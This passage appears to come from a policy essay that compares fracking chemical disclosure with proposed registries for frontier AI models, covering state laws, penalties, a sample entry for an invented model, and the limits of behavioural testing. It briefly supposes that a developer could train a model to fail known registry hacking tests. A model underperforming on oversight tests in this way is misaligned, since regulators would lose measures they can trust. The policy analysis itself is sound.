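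Separating contents from recipe is harder for AI. A developer could list its data sources without revealing their proportions or how it cleaned the data. That would protect a clever mixture of common sources but not an unusual source, such as the legal website in xAI's example, because a rival wants the name itself. The failed format change in fracking also suggests that a better template won't produce openness by itself. OpenAI has already answered the EU's question about web domains without naming any.

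The review of secrecy claims carries over well to AI because it depends mostly on procedure. Wyoming asked companies whether a trade publication had already named the supposedly secret ingredient. A reviewer could ask an AI developer whether it or its competitors had already published the same kind of information. Meta, for example, gave percentages for the sources behind its first LLaMA model but described LLaMA 2's data only as a "new mix" from public sources. There may have been a good reason for the change, but no reviewer was responsible for asking Meta to explain it.

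The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026, would let the Commerce Department set standards for the reasons developers give for redactions and set the format of their reports.

### Checking filings and punishing bad ones

Outsiders can easily tell when a developer has released a public model without the required documents, but they have no list of unreleased models to check. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A cloud company's records might reveal a large training run, but not if the developer owns its data centres.

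New York's register won't fill this gap, because it covers companies rather than models. A developer files its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Under the text the New York State Senate now publishes, the state must then publish a list of the developers that have filed.

An independent test of a model's behaviour is the closest equivalent to a water sample. New York plans to open a centre to test frontier systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Either could provide the second source that AI mostly lacks, if the testers can examine models before release.

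Penalties should work best against missing documents. New York can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register, or about $365,000 a year. The fine for failing to publish a required document is up to $1 million the first time, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of their revenue instead.

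The size of the fine may matter less than whether anyone checks that companies comply. Companies in Colorado filed most of their missing disclosures before the regulator sent its formal warnings. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

Punishing a false statement will be harder. The RAISE Act excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That seems fair, because developers understand little about some of their models' behaviour, but it means the state will have a lot to prove.

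### An entry for an imaginary model

Suppose that an invented company, Example Labs, releases a model called Heron 2. A short registry entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Can a registry standardise it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and release number | Example Labs, EL-0004-02 | Yes |
| Release date | 2 March 2027 | Yes |
| Earlier release it builds on | EL-0004-01 | Yes |
| Languages and types of output | 38 languages; text and images | Yes |
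| Intended uses and restrictions | Office work; not for medical diagnosis | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations | Yes, in bands |
| Amount of training text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Yes, in bands |
| Datasets | Common Crawl; two others withheld as trade secrets (4% of text) | Needs a definition of "dataset" |
| Dates of training data | January 2019 to June 2026 | Needs a choice of date |
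| Hacking ability | Solved 31 of 50 tasks, with ten attempts at each and safeguards off | Needs an agreed test |
| Safeguards against hacking misuse | Withheld for security | Needs a minimum level of detail |
| Energy used in training | Not known; the cloud provider has the figure | Needs a rule on what to count |

Seven of the 12 fields could go into a form today. The date field would first need a clearer definition, because OpenAI gave California and the EU starting dates about five years apart. The form would have to specify whether to report the date a web page was written, the date it was first copied or the date the developer obtained the copy.

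The hacking test shows why the conditions of a test matter as much as the score. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer that reported the first attempt and one that reported the best of ten could publish very different scores for equally capable models.

The form would need separate codes for "withheld", "not known" and "not applicable", because a blank field could mean any of them. A withheld field would need a legal ground, a one-sentence reason, an expiry date for the claim and confirmation that the regulator holds the missing text. In the dataset field, the software should accept only a registered source or the code for a withheld one. Otherwise, developers could write "publicly available data" and avoid making a secrecy claim.

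Researchers could then measure how much Example Labs had withheld. Two of its 12 fields (17%) have something withheld, as do two of its three datasets (67%), but those two datasets supply only 4% of the training text. If researchers counted whole entries, as they often did with fracking forms, they would count Heron 2 as an entry with something withheld. The company would presumably cite the 4% figure, while its critics would cite the 67%. The registry should publish all of these measures, since even a small dataset could contain the most dangerous or legally doubtful material.

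When Example Labs updates the model, it should file a new entry and leave the old one in place, because an investigator needs to know what a developer had disclosed at the time of an incident. Companies may have changed some early FracFocus forms without leaving a record.

### What an ingredient list can do that a model's entry can't

A doctor who finds methanol on a fracking form can look up what it does to the body, because methanol is the same substance in every well. Heron 2's entry doesn't allow a similar lookup, because most of what people fear from advanced AI is its behaviour, and a developer can test only a sample of that.

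Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the developer would need roughly 30,000 tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones customers set. At ten million tasks a day, the model would do something dangerous about 1,000 times a day. Anthropic's September system card reported some misbehaviour that was even rarer than one in 10,000.

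A clean test result is much weaker evidence than a complete ingredient list, and a registry that showed the two in similar-looking fields could mislead people. The registry should at least show the number of trials beside each test result.

Models also change after release, whereas a fracking form describes a finished job. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers were updating their models' weights almost weekly and that researchers were working on models that learn continually. It argues that governments should regulate companies rather than individual models. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. With weekly updates, a model would change about 26 times between checks.

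Regulating companies makes sense for safety practices, but an investigator would need to know which version a person used on a given day. New York requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide which models qualify. This gives them a reason to define the term narrowly. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write the criteria instead, which seems better.

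A third difference is that some AI disclosures can be dangerous. Naming a biocide is unlikely to help anyone sabotage a well, but a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help a criminal do the same. Even a high score for hacking shows criminals which model to try. Developers can usually publish a result without the method behind it, but some results will be sensitive too.

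AI developers will also make far fewer filings. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by early 2025. There are surely more now, although the state safety laws start at 10²⁶. Hundreds of companies have filed with FracFocus, and they fracture thousands of wells a year. The economists who studied salt in streams needed thousands of wells to detect an effect, so there are too few AI developers for similar research. Anonymised incident figures will also be fairly easy to trace to a company. But a small team of experts could read every AI filing carefully, which no state seems to have done with its fracking forms.

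### When disclosure rules work

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies "targeted transparency", in which a government compels companies to publish specific facts in a standard format to achieve a specific aim. Calorie counts on menus are an example. The book analyses 18 disclosure policies and finds that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers.

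According to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a transparency policy needs a company to publish the information, people to understand it and act differently, and the company to notice and change its behaviour in the way legislators wanted. A failure at any step can stop the process.

Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows, so customers would see them while deciding where to eat. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost revenue. State schemes for disclosing medical errors did much worse. Errors were hard to distinguish from unavoidable bad outcomes, patients often had little choice of hospital, and few people were present when an error occurred.

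AI incident reports are much more like the hospital schemes than the restaurant grades, because they too depend on difficult judgements and on evidence that few outsiders can see. The state laws also keep AI incident reports from customers altogether.

Mortgage lending is a more hopeful precedent. Since 1975, US banks have had to disclose data on the mortgages they grant, which now includes borrowers' race and income. Few borrowers would study those figures, but campaign groups used them to build cases against particular banks, and regulators considered them when banks wanted to merge. Fung and colleagues rate the policy as highly effective. Ordinary users won't read a 200-page system card either, so an AI registry would probably depend on journalists, researchers and large business customers to act on what it contained. The fracking evidence fits this pattern, since salt levels in streams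 seem to have fallen further where there was a local newspaper or environmental group.

Companies also learn to improve the published number instead of the thing it measures. When US factories had to report toxic pollution, some may have switched to chemicals that weren't on the list, and others changed only how they estimated their emissions. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) warns that hospitals that must disclose some safety measures may neglect others or discourage high-risk patients. If Example Labs knows which 50 hacking tasks the registry uses, it can train Heron 3 to fail them. The registry would need to change its tests regularly and keep some secret.

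Weil and colleagues think governments should consider tools other than disclosure when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, when companies can't explain it clearly or when the agency can't run the system. There is agreement on how to measure computing power and release dates, but mostly not yet on how to measure dangerous behaviour. The alternatives include safety standards and bans. Governments can also combine these with disclosure, as Colorado did with its ban on certain fracking chemicals.

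### Telling the regulator instead of the public

Carnegie Endowment (2023) called for national registries of AI models slightly more capable than GPT-4. But supporters of a registry don't necessarily want the public to read it. McKernon and colleagues recommend that it be "pragmatically confidential and secure", even though the fields they propose cover little that would help an attacker.

There is a good case for reporting privately to a regulator. A developer can hand over its raw test results and an exact account of how testers got past its safeguards without helping criminals or competitors. It also has less reason to write vaguely, because people suing it can't simply read the filing online. Private reports can cover internal models that the public has never heard of, which are the ones Narayan worries about. Few members of the public could do much with the details of a model's training,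 whereas a resident can use a fracking form to choose a water test.

Audits could make private reporting more reliable. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organisations would assess how well "very large" developers control catastrophic risks. A developer would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give auditors a strong reason to find faults, which they might not have if they cared only about being hired again.

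The fracking record is less encouraging about how regulators use information that only they can see. Wyoming's regulator demanded much fuller reasons for secrecy only after landowner and environmental groups sued. Colorado's regulator had apparently received filings that didn't appear on its website, and most of the missing disclosures arrived around the time of an outside audit. In both states, outsiders could challenge the regulator because they could see that something was missing. If both the filings and the list of who had filed had been secret, outsiders would have had little evidence for a challenge.

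An AI regulator might do better because it would have far fewer documents to read. But it would deal with a few very rich companies that know much more about the technology than the regulator's staff. Weil and colleagues list regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, among the reasons that disclosure policies lose their value. If public pressure is what made drilling companies more careful, private reporting also removes that pressure.

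The choice can be made separately for each part of a document. Publicly traded companies publish standard accounts, and independent auditors check them. Similarly, Example Labs could publish its hacking score and send its description of the safeguards to the regulator. The public entry would show that something was withheld and why. The regulator could report how many withheld fields it had received, how many it had examined and how many claims it had rejected, without revealing the secrets.

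Narayan suggests that New York could use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential safety reports with other states. Another state might notice something New York missed, but the public would still need those counts to know whether either state had looked at the reports.
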